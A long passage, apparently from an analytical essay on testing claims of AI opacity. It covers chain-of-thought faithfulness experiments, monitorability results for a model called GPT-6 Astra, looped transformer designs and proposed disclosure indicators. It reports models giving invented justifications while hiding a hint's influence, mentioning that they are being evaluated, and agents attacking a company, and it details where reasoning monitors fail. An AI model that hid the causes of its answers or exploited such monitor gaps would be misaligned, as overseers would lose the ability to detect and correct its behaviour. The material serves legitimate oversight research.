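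Some visible answers do fit the critics' description. One question was about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, and the hint pointed to the false statement that mineral deposits are less likely to block their catheters. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained medical evidence for a different option, but its answer defended the hinted one on the grounds that diabetes dilutes the urine and so leaves fewer minerals to form deposits. Young found none of that argument in the reasoning. The justification was invented, and a reader could have noticed the mismatch only by seeing the reasoning as well as the answer.

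### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

An explanation can omit a cause and still be accurate about the causes it mentions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They ran it on three small language models, with three kinds of hint and three sets of questions, and it classed at least 80% of the relevant responses as unfaithful. In another test of those responses, they replaced all of the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

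This shows that the model's answer sometimes depends on the text. The text could still be misleading, because a hint could lead the model to write a bad argument for C, and that argument could then lead it to answer C. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that reasoning that omits the hint can carry part of the hint's influence to the answer. A reader of that reasoning would see an argument that affected the answer, but would not learn why the model had argued for C.

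They also generated many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Google's gemma-3-4b-it. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since a response with room for only some of the model's reasons will sometimes include the hint. But any rate above zero rises with more responses. If each response independently mentions the hint with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. At that rate, a user who receives one response would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. When the researchers put the hint in data tags or marked the hinted option with black squares, extra responses made little difference.

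### Easy hints and hard ones

A second reply is that if a task is too hard to do without writing out intermediate steps, the steps should appear in the text. But a model can copy an answer from a professor's note without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the note. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* gives a similar example, a history question. A probe trained on the model's internal activity predicted the correct answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended, yet the model still wrote that it needed to "recall" the answer.

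Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Google's Gemini models, using GPQA questions with no hint, a simple hint or a complex one. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. Their complex hints required a calculation. For example, with letters numbered from A = 0, a hint might give the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hinted answer is C.

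Dhoot and Hao used 60 questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They counted how often a model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that option when given no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was at most 5 points. When models followed a complex hint, they wrote out the calculation, as Emmons and colleagues had also found.

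The result is encouraging but rests on few useful cases, because models rarely followed the complex hints. Dhoot and Hao note that their experiment cannot show whether models ignored these hints because they could not work them out or because they were less inclined to follow them.

METR avoided the problem by instructing the models to use the clues. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B on mathematics questions with whole-number answers, keeping only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer was then almost certainly due to the clue, since guessing a number is much harder than guessing one of four letters. METR measured the difficulty of each of its 131 clues by asking the models to solve the clue immediately, with no reasoning. All three clues it had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial by this standard.

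Among 21,272 responses that used clues too hard to solve without reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard was more lenient than Anthropic's. A response that worked through a clue's arithmetic but claimed the numbers had come in a dream would pass, because it showed the steps.

METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the question, the reasoning and the answer, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that had used one and 96.2% of those that had not. It still detected about 99% of the cases where the clue was easy enough to use without reasoning, even though the first model never acknowledged many of these clues in its reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore omit the cause of an answer and still show that something is wrong, for instance by reaching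 a correct result without a derivation that supports it.

These figures come from an artificial setting. The models could not solve the questions they answered with clues but could solve those they answered without them, so o3 may have partly detected the difference in difficulty. A monitor with these rates would also raise many false alarms if clue use were rare. If 10 of 10,000 responses used a clue, it would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 380.

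METR's conclusion covers complex behaviour, such as planning or writing code to cheat a test. METR says that reasoning may reveal little about simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a job application. Similarly, a language model could count the loan applicant's postcode against her without mentioning it, so the postcode swap would test her suspicion better than reading the model's reasoning.

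### Four properties that need separate evidence

METR's results separate the faithfulness of the reasoning from its monitorability, which the hint experiments had often failed to distinguish. Monitorability is how well a given monitor, human or machine, can detect a given behaviour from the reasoning and the output. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence for one does not establish the other, and distinguish four properties in all.

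| Property | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any reasoning? | Access to the text |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | Signs of a step in the model's internal activity, and tests of whether it affects the output |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers find a small part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Interventions on that part |
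| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the behaviour? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a baseline |

How well an observer can judge a model's reasoning also depends on what they can see. The closest view is of the model's internal activity, followed by the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation shown to users. Each step away from the internal activity may drop a hesitation or correction that a monitor needs, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues tested only the first two views.

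### A monitor that failed despite having the reference answer

In their first case study, the researchers asked DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, to look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They trained probes to detect from the model's internal activity whether its analysis contained three steps: identifying a flaw, tracing how data reached it and assessing whether an attacker could exploit it. The probes did well, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. The researchers had also recorded the activity while the model reread its own analysis, so the probes may have detected what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its verdict.

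An intervention gave better evidence. The researchers replaced the model's activity along the probe's "identifies a flaw" direction with an average value. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. The model also stopped identifying a flaw in 13 of the 27 cases where it had done so before. These results are only weak evidence that the direction affects the output, because the p-value for the verdict changes is 0.051 and the researchers could compare both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases.

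They then used a jury of three OpenAI models to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. They gave the jury the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. They scored the jury's labels against those of human reviewers, with a baseline that labeled every analysis correct.

| Model that wrote the analyses | Analyses | Jury's accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
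| DeepSeek-14B | 59 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one incorrect analysis, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. In the C programming language, a null character marks the end of a text. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop there, so the memory is sufficient. All three jurors accepted the claim, but both human reviewers rejected it.

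The jury already had everything it needed to spot the error, so making the model write more openly would not have helped. Someone who knew only the jury's score might have blamed unfaithful reasoning and tried that anyway. A second expert who received the same material agreed moderately well with the first reviewer, while the jury agreed only slightly with either.

The score of 0.42 may understate how well the jury performs in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues chose test cases that overrepresented its errors. When they merged "partially correct" with "incorrect", its accuracy on DeepSeek-14B rose to 0.66, above the baseline of 0.53, though the difference was not statistically significant. They accept that stronger monitors may do better. But once a monitor is better than human reviewers, its agreement with their labels is no longer a good measure of its quality, and researchers would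 need another check, such as running the attack that an analysis describes.

### A monitor that succeeded without needing the reasoning

In the second case study, the researchers returned to the professor's hint. They gave DeepSeek-14B 398 questions, each in four versions: with no hint, with an expert endorsing a wrong answer, with the user stating a belief in that answer, and with a wrong answer moved to position A. The expert's endorsement had the largest effect. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without a hint but chose the wrong answer when the expert endorsed it.

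GPT-5.4 then classified 22 answers, 11 changed and 11 unchanged, and got all 22 right. Its input included the question, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. But every changed answer was wrong and every unchanged answer was right, so a rule that compared the final answer with the answer key also scored 22 out of 22. GPT-5.4 may have used the reasoning, but the test could not show that it did. A fairer test would include wrong answers that the model gives without any hint.

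The researchers also looked for a small part of the model that controlled the effect. They copied internal activity from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how far the model moved back towards the correct answer. If m is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the hinted one, the share restored is

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Suppose the margin is 2 without the hint, −1 with it and 0.5 after the copying. Then R = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, so the copied activity restored half of the lost margin. If a part of the model specifically controlled the hint's effect, copying its activity should restore more of the margin in cases where the hint had changed the answer than in cases where it had not.

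None of seven such tests established this. In one, the researchers searched six layers and 24 positions in the text and found places where the changed cases stood out. But some of these 144 places should stand out by chance, and the effect disappeared when the researchers tried the chosen places on cases outside the search. The effect may depend on many parts of the model at once, or the method may have missed the right one. Li and colleagues caution that the result does not show that the reasoning is unfaithful.

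They also found that the reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of 30 cases, or about 22. The expert had changed the answer in only nine of the 30, so at least 13 of the mentions came from cases where the answer had stayed the same. A mention therefore isn't good evidence that the expert influenced the answer, just as the lack of one isn't good evidence that a hint had no influence.

### The licensing statement

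Li and colleagues propose attaching a "licensing statement" to every claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning, to prevent people from substituting one kind of evidence for another. "Licensing" here means that evidence justifies a conclusion. The statement lists the property claimed, the material the researchers examined, and each link between that evidence and the conclusion. It marks a link as supported if a test backed it, unsupported if a test failed to back it, and assumed if nobody tested it.

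Their example is a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims of authority. The evidence comes from the second case study.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to its reasoning | Many texts mention the expert, but no test confirmed that they reflect the computation | Unsupported |
| From the reasoning to the answer | None | Assumed |
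| From the reasoning and answer to the monitor | 22 of 22 correct | Supported |

A conclusion is justified if all the links it requires are supported, conditionally justified if some are assumed and none is unsupported, and unjustified if any is unsupported. The university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like these. It may treat the answers as based on the written reasoning only if someone tests the second link, for example by editing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. It is not justified in presenting the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

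Many of the papers that Barez and colleagues counted show that reasoning is visible and conclude that the model is interpretable. The statement would have caught this mistake. But the categories can put a developer who tests a link at a disadvantage. If the result is inconclusive, the developer must mark the link unsupported, which blocks the conclusion, whereas a developer who never tests it can mark it assumed and claim a conditional licence. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring the developer to specify how to test each assumed link, but a reader should still not prefer an untested claim to one with an inconclusive test.

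The third link also needs a more exact description, because it counts as supported even though the answer-only rule did equally well. The link therefore justifies using the monitor, but not claiming that reading the reasoning helps. Li and colleagues' full template includes the baseline, so readers can see this. Someone who complains that a newer commercial model, such as GPT-6 Astra, has become harder to monitor could make the complaint more specific by giving the same details: the monitor, the behaviour it looks for, and how much better it does with the reasoning than with the answer alone.

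## GPT-6 Astra and the complaint that its reasoning is harder to monitor

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of its safety tests, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. Outsiders who complain about opacity often have no measurements, but here the developer published some. Critics blamed the decline on a new design, known from press reports, that would let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's results are good evidence that monitorability declined, but much weaker evidence about why.

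### What OpenAI measured

In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra performs a task and a second model acts as the monitor, answering a question about what Astra did. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Some questions are about whether a hint influenced the answer, as in the earlier hint experiments. Others are about which steps Astra took to solve a mathematics problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. OpenAI gave the monitor three different views of the same work:

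- reasoning only: the task and the chain of thought
- actions only: the task, the final output, and the model's use of tools such as a file editor
- full context: all of these, which is also what OpenAI's monitoring system receives when customers use Astra

The g-mean² score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

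| What the monitor receives | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Full context | Lower at most lengths of output |

The reasoning-only score fell mostly because Astra writes less than Sol and more often writes almost nothing, which leaves the monitor less text to judge. On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. It remained on two others, including one about health questions. In that test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning supported them with what looked like independent grounds.

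Comparing reasoning of equal length is the right way to test whether Astra's is less informative per word. But customers choose the model's effort level, not the length of its reasoning, so a comparison by effort level is closer to what they would experience. At medium effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test of the reasoning alone.

The improvement in the actions-only score is partly real. On two tests, Astra's final answers cited the hint more often than Sol's did. On two others, OpenAI attributes the difference mostly to the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

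The tests could exaggerate the decline if Sol follows its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's. Some of OpenAI's reported results also rested on as few as three real cases. A stricter test would use another company's monitor and more cases.

### Tasks done without written reasoning

OpenAI also tested Astra with written reasoning switched off and found that the set of tasks it could do was "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggested that the time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to customers, but the result still matters because a model that can do a task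 without writing out its reasoning has less need to write it out when reasoning is switched on.

Astra also scored higher on controllability, the ability to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This makes its written reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, though it does not show that Astra disguises its reasoning in ordinary use.

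OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task requires. It concluded that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning, which fits METR's finding that models show their work on hard clues. However, this conclusion is less reassuring because Astra can now do more without written reasoning, including more kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's main defence is that Astra behaves better. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flagging system relied on written reasoning, part of the drop could be misbehaviour it missed. Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting. Because of this and the short testing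 period, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI also says that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. That fairly describes the findings about evasion, but the lower scores in the table come from tests in which nobody told Astra to hide anything.

### The reported looped design

In the week of the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) explained the method and collected the reactions for Fortune in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*.

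Most language models use a kind of network called a transformer. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through a stack of layers once before the model produces the next token. If a calculation needs more steps than the stack has layers, the model has to output an intermediate result as text and continue on the next pass. A looped transformer sends the output of one block of layers back through the same block several times before the model produces the next token.

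Suppose a network has 60 layers and each performs one step of a calculation. A calculation of 600 steps, each depending on the one before, takes ten passes through the network, so the model writes at least nine tokens before its answer. Now suppose 20 of the layers run four times per pass. Each pass then contains 40 + (20 × 4) = 120 steps, so the same calculation takes five passes and the model can write as few as four tokens before its answer. The additional steps happen inside the network, where someone reading the reasoning can't follow them.

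Looping reuses the same weights, so a developer can get better performance from a model of a given size. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He also writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. That would be true only if looping had entirely replaced written reasoning, but OpenAI's tests show that Astra still writes a chain of thought.

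Davies and Bearman (2026) wrote in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a November report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the design. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Their statement suggests that Astra uses some looping, but it doesn't show how much.

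Pachocki also thought that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability. It gives no such assurance about the increase in tasks Astra can do without writing, which a looped design should affect most directly. But OpenAI found that the two increases were correlated, so whatever explains one may help explain the other.

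A developer could test whether looping makes reasoning harder to monitor by training a looped model and an ordinary one on the same data, then comparing their monitorability at equal ability. Outside researchers could do this with small models, but only OpenAI could do it near Astra's scale.

### Which criticisms can be measured?

Some critics objected to what Astra could already do, and others objected to the precedent it set. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that the model appears to write out less of its reasoning. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

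Two Democratic senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Blumenthal (2026) treated the reported design as fact when he asked what the company had done to assess whether "recurrent depth" would affect oversight. Chris Van Hollen asked what standard of risk OpenAI had applied in approving the release. According to TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, a Chinese news summary of his letter, he wanted OpenAI to stop offering any model it could not show was sufficiently monitorable.

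| Criticism | What someone could measure |
|---|---|
| The design is "potentially reckless" (Peter Wildeford, AI Policy Network) | Nothing, as it stands |
| If the press reports are true, OpenAI seems to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines (Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI) | Whether a design crosses the line, once someone has written down where it is |
| Other companies might go further (Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project) | How much later models compute without writing, though no result for Astra could refute it |
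| Astra does less of its thinking out loud (Semafor) | The length of its reasoning, and its scores with reasoning switched off |
| OpenAI should withdraw models that it cannot show to be monitorable (Van Hollen) | A detection rate, once someone has set the minimum |
| How did OpenAI assess the effect of recurrent depth? (Blumenthal) | The difference between looped and ordinary models in the same tests |

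Wildeford's reason is more testable than his verdict. He pointed out that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Someone could test this by giving one team the complete records of such an incident and another team the same records without the reasoning, then comparing how much each could reconstruct. If both teams did equally well, his argument would be much weaker.

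In AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responds to Van Hollen and another senator by citing the company's investigation of the July attack. The spokesperson does not mention Astra's monitorability in the quoted remarks.

### Five indicators

Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a small set of indicators with each model. They started with 21 candidates, scored them for qualities such as informativeness and ease of checking, and consulted about ten researchers. They then chose an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on:

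- **Outside access and architecture details.** Qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check whether the design allows complex reasoning without it.
- **Readability.** A language model, calibrated against human ratings, scores the reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).
- **Faithfulness.** Several tests check whether the reasoning acknowledges hints that changed the answer, and whether the model does worse when someone alters or rewords the reasoning.
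- **Detection.** The developer reports the share of harmful behaviour that its monitoring system misses.
- **Uplift.** The developer reports how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than without it.

For the detection indicator, the developer should report false alarms as well as the share of missed cases, because a monitor could avoid missing any cases by flagging everything. OpenAI's g-mean² score takes both into account.

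Uplift is the detection rate with the reasoning text minus the detection rate from actions alone. In an invented example, an auditor gives two models 1,000 tasks each, and each model does something harmful in 100 of them. She adjusts every monitor so that it wrongly flags 5% of the other 900 tasks, which prevents any monitor from raising its detection rate just by flagging more tasks. The table shows several possible results for the newer model.

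| Model | Caught from actions alone | Caught from actions and reasoning | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 55 | 85 | 30 points |
| Newer model, if nothing has changed | 55 | 85 | 30 points |
| Newer model, if its reasoning reveals less | 55 | 65 | 10 points |
| Newer model, if its actions reveal more | 75 | 85 | 10 points |
| Newer model, if both have changed | 65 | 75 | 10 points |

An uplift of 10 points can therefore mean that the monitor catches 20 fewer harmful cases than before, 10 fewer, or the same number. If the uplift shrank only because the actions became more revealing, oversight is as good as before and the reasoning is less necessary. Davies and Bearman recognize both explanations for a shrinking uplift, which is a good reason to publish the two detection rates along with the difference.

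Astra's reported results most resemble the last row. The actions-only score rose and the full-context score fell at most lengths, so the gap between them must have shrunk at those lengths. The evidence for the complaint is the fall in the full-context score, because that monitor did worse even with everything available.

| Indicator | Result that would support the complaint | Result that would count against it | Can outsiders check it? |
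|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Astra can compute for much longer than Sol before it writes | The two are about equal | Not without details of the design |
| Readability | Astra's reasoning scores lower than Sol's on the same tasks | It scores the same or higher | Only with the raw reasoning |
| Faithfulness | Astra acknowledges influential hints less often | It acknowledges them as often or more | Only with the raw reasoning, and some tests also require editing it |
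| Detection | A monitor misses more harm at the same false alarm rate | It misses the same amount or less | With their own monitor, but not with OpenAI's |
| Uplift | It falls because detection with the reasoning falls | Detection with the reasoning holds up | Only the actions-only half |

No single result can refute every version of the complaint, because Astra's reasoning could be perfectly readable and still omit what matters. The strongest refutation would be an independent test in which full-context monitors caught at least as much harm by Astra as by Sol, at the effort settings customers use and with enough cases to detect a modest decline. OpenAI's own results suggest that monitors catch less harm by Astra than by Sol.

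Outside evaluators' access to a model can be very limited. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. To measure a decline in monitorability, an outsider needs access to the earlier model's reasoning as well as the new one's.

### How the three developers compare

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. They gave all three a "full" mark for uplift and "partial" marks for the other four indicators. They conclude that reporting the whole set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. Their marks support a weaker conclusion, since none of the three had fully reported any indicator except uplift. A partial mark could mean that a developer had tested only one kind of task or had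 published the result in a research paper instead of a system card.

Other developers have reported difficulties too. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, as "more challenging compared to past models". It also described the model's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", and found it no more controllable than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for length. Anthropic reported a slight increase in controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1, though its more powerful models were improving on its measure of unfaithful reasoning.

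These reports give some support to Pachocki's view that monitoring is getting harder for reasons other than architecture, but the support is limited because outsiders don't know the other companies' designs in detail either. No one can tell from the published figures which company's models are easiest to monitor, since each company chooses its own tests, monitors and definitions.

Developers have reasons to withhold the raw reasoning and architectural details that outsiders would need. Competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, which may also contain dangerous information omitted from the final answer. Anthropic has said that architectural details carry a high risk of leaking. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend access only for qualified groups, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. METR has already read raw reasoning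 from several developers' internal models under agreed terms, so such access is practical.

### Repairs adopted and proposed

OpenAI responded to the decline by monitoring more of what Astra does. Gizmodo quotes its promise of "additional chain-of-thought monitoring", and the company now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, both internally and for customers. This could more than make up for a less informative chain of thought. If a company monitored half of its model's tasks and caught 85% of the harm in them, it would catch 42.5% of all harm, assuming harm is spread evenly across tasks. If it then monitored every task but caught only 75% of the harm, it would still catch more overall. Once it monitors every task, however, it can't offset a further decline by expanding coverage, so the total caught would fall.

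OpenAI is also trying to find out why controllability rose and whether it can reverse the change. It is studying ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly, and training methods that encourage openness without teaching models to hide things. It says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not published the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra is to it. If OpenAI committed to a minimum full-context detection rate on a fixed set of tests, outsiders could see whether it had broken this promise.

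Davies and Bearman describe two other proposals. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. In the looped network example, this would be 120 steps instead of 60. Outsiders would verify the figure, which would largely settle the argument about Astra's design without revealing the design. The figure would need to accompany the detection results, because it would not show whether monitors catch less. Shah and Dragan would require any developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitorability has not declined, which would put the burden of proof on the company instead of its critics.

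OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability but still released the model, and kept it on the market despite heavy criticism. Davies and Bearman infer from this that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough. Companies that measure less may also be criticized less, a risk that a common set of required tests would reduce.

In November, a day after OpenAI released a newer model, Senator Van Hollen called for laws to hold AI companies accountable, according to CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action …*. Running the September tests on the newer model, with the same monitor and effort settings, would show whether the decline has continued.

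## What the cases share and where they differ

The complaints about Astra, like those about the pneumonia networks and COMPAS, became easier to settle once someone supplied a few missing details. Much the same details matter in all seven cases. A testable objection specifies:

- who cannot see what
- which part is at fault: the data, the target, the model, an explanation of the model, or the institution that uses it
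- what quantity would show the fault, and in which population
- what baseline to compare it with
- what result would refute the objection
- what access the test requires
- what repair follows, and how someone will check that it worked

An objection is testable when it specifies a quantity, a baseline and a result that would refute it. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) likewise require that explanations scientists draw from AI models be testable. The remaining details determine whether anyone can run the test and act on the result. A testable objection may still do little for the person who raises it, for example if only the manufacturer can run the test.

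Most of the cases involved several objections. The table takes one from each.

| Objection | Who could not see what | Part at fault | Quantity and population | Baseline | Refuting result | Access needed | Repair and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model: asthma lowers the predicted risk | Developers, what their networks had learned | Data, which omitted the care patients received | Sign of the asthma effect, in hospital patients | The same patient without asthma | Asthma raises the risk or leaves it unchanged | The model | Edit the asthma term; no check on patients |
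| COMPAS: false positives fall more heavily on Black defendants | Defendants, the formula | Disputed: the score, the arrest data or the courts' use of it | False positive rate, in Broward County | White defendants | Similar rates | Scores and court records | None agreed |
| Health programme: equal scores hide unequal need | Hospitals, how sick patients with equal scores were | Target, which was cost | Chronic conditions at equal scores, in insured patients | White patients with the same score | Equal health at equal scores | Scores and health records; the label to find the cause | New label; gap fell 84% in existing records |
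| Saliency maps: the map ignores what the network learned | Users, whether the map reflected the network | Explanation | Similarity of two maps, on standard images | A randomized network | The map clearly changes | Weights, and training data for one test | Run the tests before relying on a method |
| Sparse autoencoders: features are no better than random ones | Researchers, whether the features were real | Explanation | Scores on several measures, for open models | Partly random autoencoders | A clear lead over the baselines | Weights | Report the baselines with every new design |
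| Chain of thought: the reasoning omits what changed the answer | Readers, what caused the answer | Explanation | Share of changed answers that mention the hint, on test questions | The same question without the hint | A share near 100% | Raw reasoning | State which links have evidence; benefit untested |
| Astra: monitors catch less | Outsiders, the raw reasoning and the design | Model, though the cause is unsettled | Full-context detection score, on OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitors catch as much as before | Raw reasoning from both models | Wider monitoring; no published minimum |

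### Gaps in the table

The health programme's row is the closest to complete, because retraining the model on a new label showed which part was at fault. A measured gap alone does not show this, so the rows for COMPAS and Astra do not identify a cause.

In three cases, the explanation was at fault, so the test provides little evidence about the model itself. A network may classify bone X-rays well even if its saliency map is useless. Evidence against the map is a reason to stop consulting it, but rejecting the network requires separate evidence.

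Several results looked better than they were because they were reported without baselines. COMPAS's accuracy on violent crime and the monitor's perfect score on swayed answers both seemed impressive until someone calculated what a trivial rule would score.

The entries for refuting results are also too vague. A company could describe rates that differ by four percentage points as "similar", while a critic would call the difference a disparity. Both sides could prevent this dispute by agreeing on a threshold before they see the data, but they might still disagree about which rate matters.

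The evidence is weakest for the repairs. Neither the edited pneumonia model nor the new health score was tested on patients it had selected. The cases also cannot show how often complaints about opacity are right. All seven are included because someone managed to test something, and complaints that nobody could test would have left no results to compare.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Even a good test can lead to too strong a conclusion. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims about neural networks, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers name the exact quantity they want to know, the intervention that would reveal it, and the rival explanations that the evidence does not rule out. They sort questions into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

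| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does activity in this layer predict refusal? | Someone can read refusal off this layer | The layer produces the refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it works on new attacks |
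| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, would different activity have made it refuse? | The change would have worked for that request | The same change would work for other requests |

An intervention can test whether a pattern of activity associated with refusal also causes it. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 requests, and the pattern is strong for half of them. The model refuses 450 of those 500 requests and 50 of the other 500, so the pattern predicts refusal very well. A researcher then forces the pattern to be strong for all 1,000 requests. If the pattern causes refusal, total refusals should rise from 500 towards 900. If they stay near 500, something else probably causes both the pattern and the refusals, such as an earlier layer that detects dangerous topics.

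Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single request, because a researcher can rerun the same network on the same request with the activity changed, whereas a doctor cannot go back and treat the same patient differently. But the researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed, as Joshi and colleagues point out, and the result may not apply to other requests.

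An objection does not have to reach the highest level, as long as its wording matches the evidence. ProPublica's error rates are associations, and a claim about unequal error rates requires nothing more. Testing the claim that COMPAS relies on answers about employment requires intervening on those answers. Rodríguez asked whether his own score would have been lower if the official had filled in the form correctly. That is a counterfactual question about one person, which a table of error rates for Broward County could not have answered.

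In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The researchers call these *potential* gaps because the result depends on whether one takes verbs such as "encodes" to imply a cause, and readers differ on this.

Rival explanations are hardest to separate when they fit the available data equally well. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation system trained on examples in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. To translate "the doctor" into Spanish, the system must choose a gender. A neuron that is active whenever it chooses the masculine form might represent "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading suggests that the system infers gender from the profession. Any number of similar examples would fit both readings, so the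 researcher needs a case where they differ, such as a female doctor or a man in another job.

This is why Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's workings to be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. A finding is reproducible if it holds up in repeated runs and under small changes to the data, and predictive if it can be used to forecast what the model will do in new conditions. They judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards: sparse autoencoders, probes, attention maps (which show how strongly a model links different parts of its input) and models that experts constrain to use named concepts. In their view, attention maps meet none of the three.

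Boge and Mosig offer a way to measure how well a new result separates two rivals. If H is a hypothesis, E the new evidence and B everything already known, the explanatory power of H is

[P(H | E, B) − P(H | not E, B)] / [P(H | E, B) + P(H | not E, B)]

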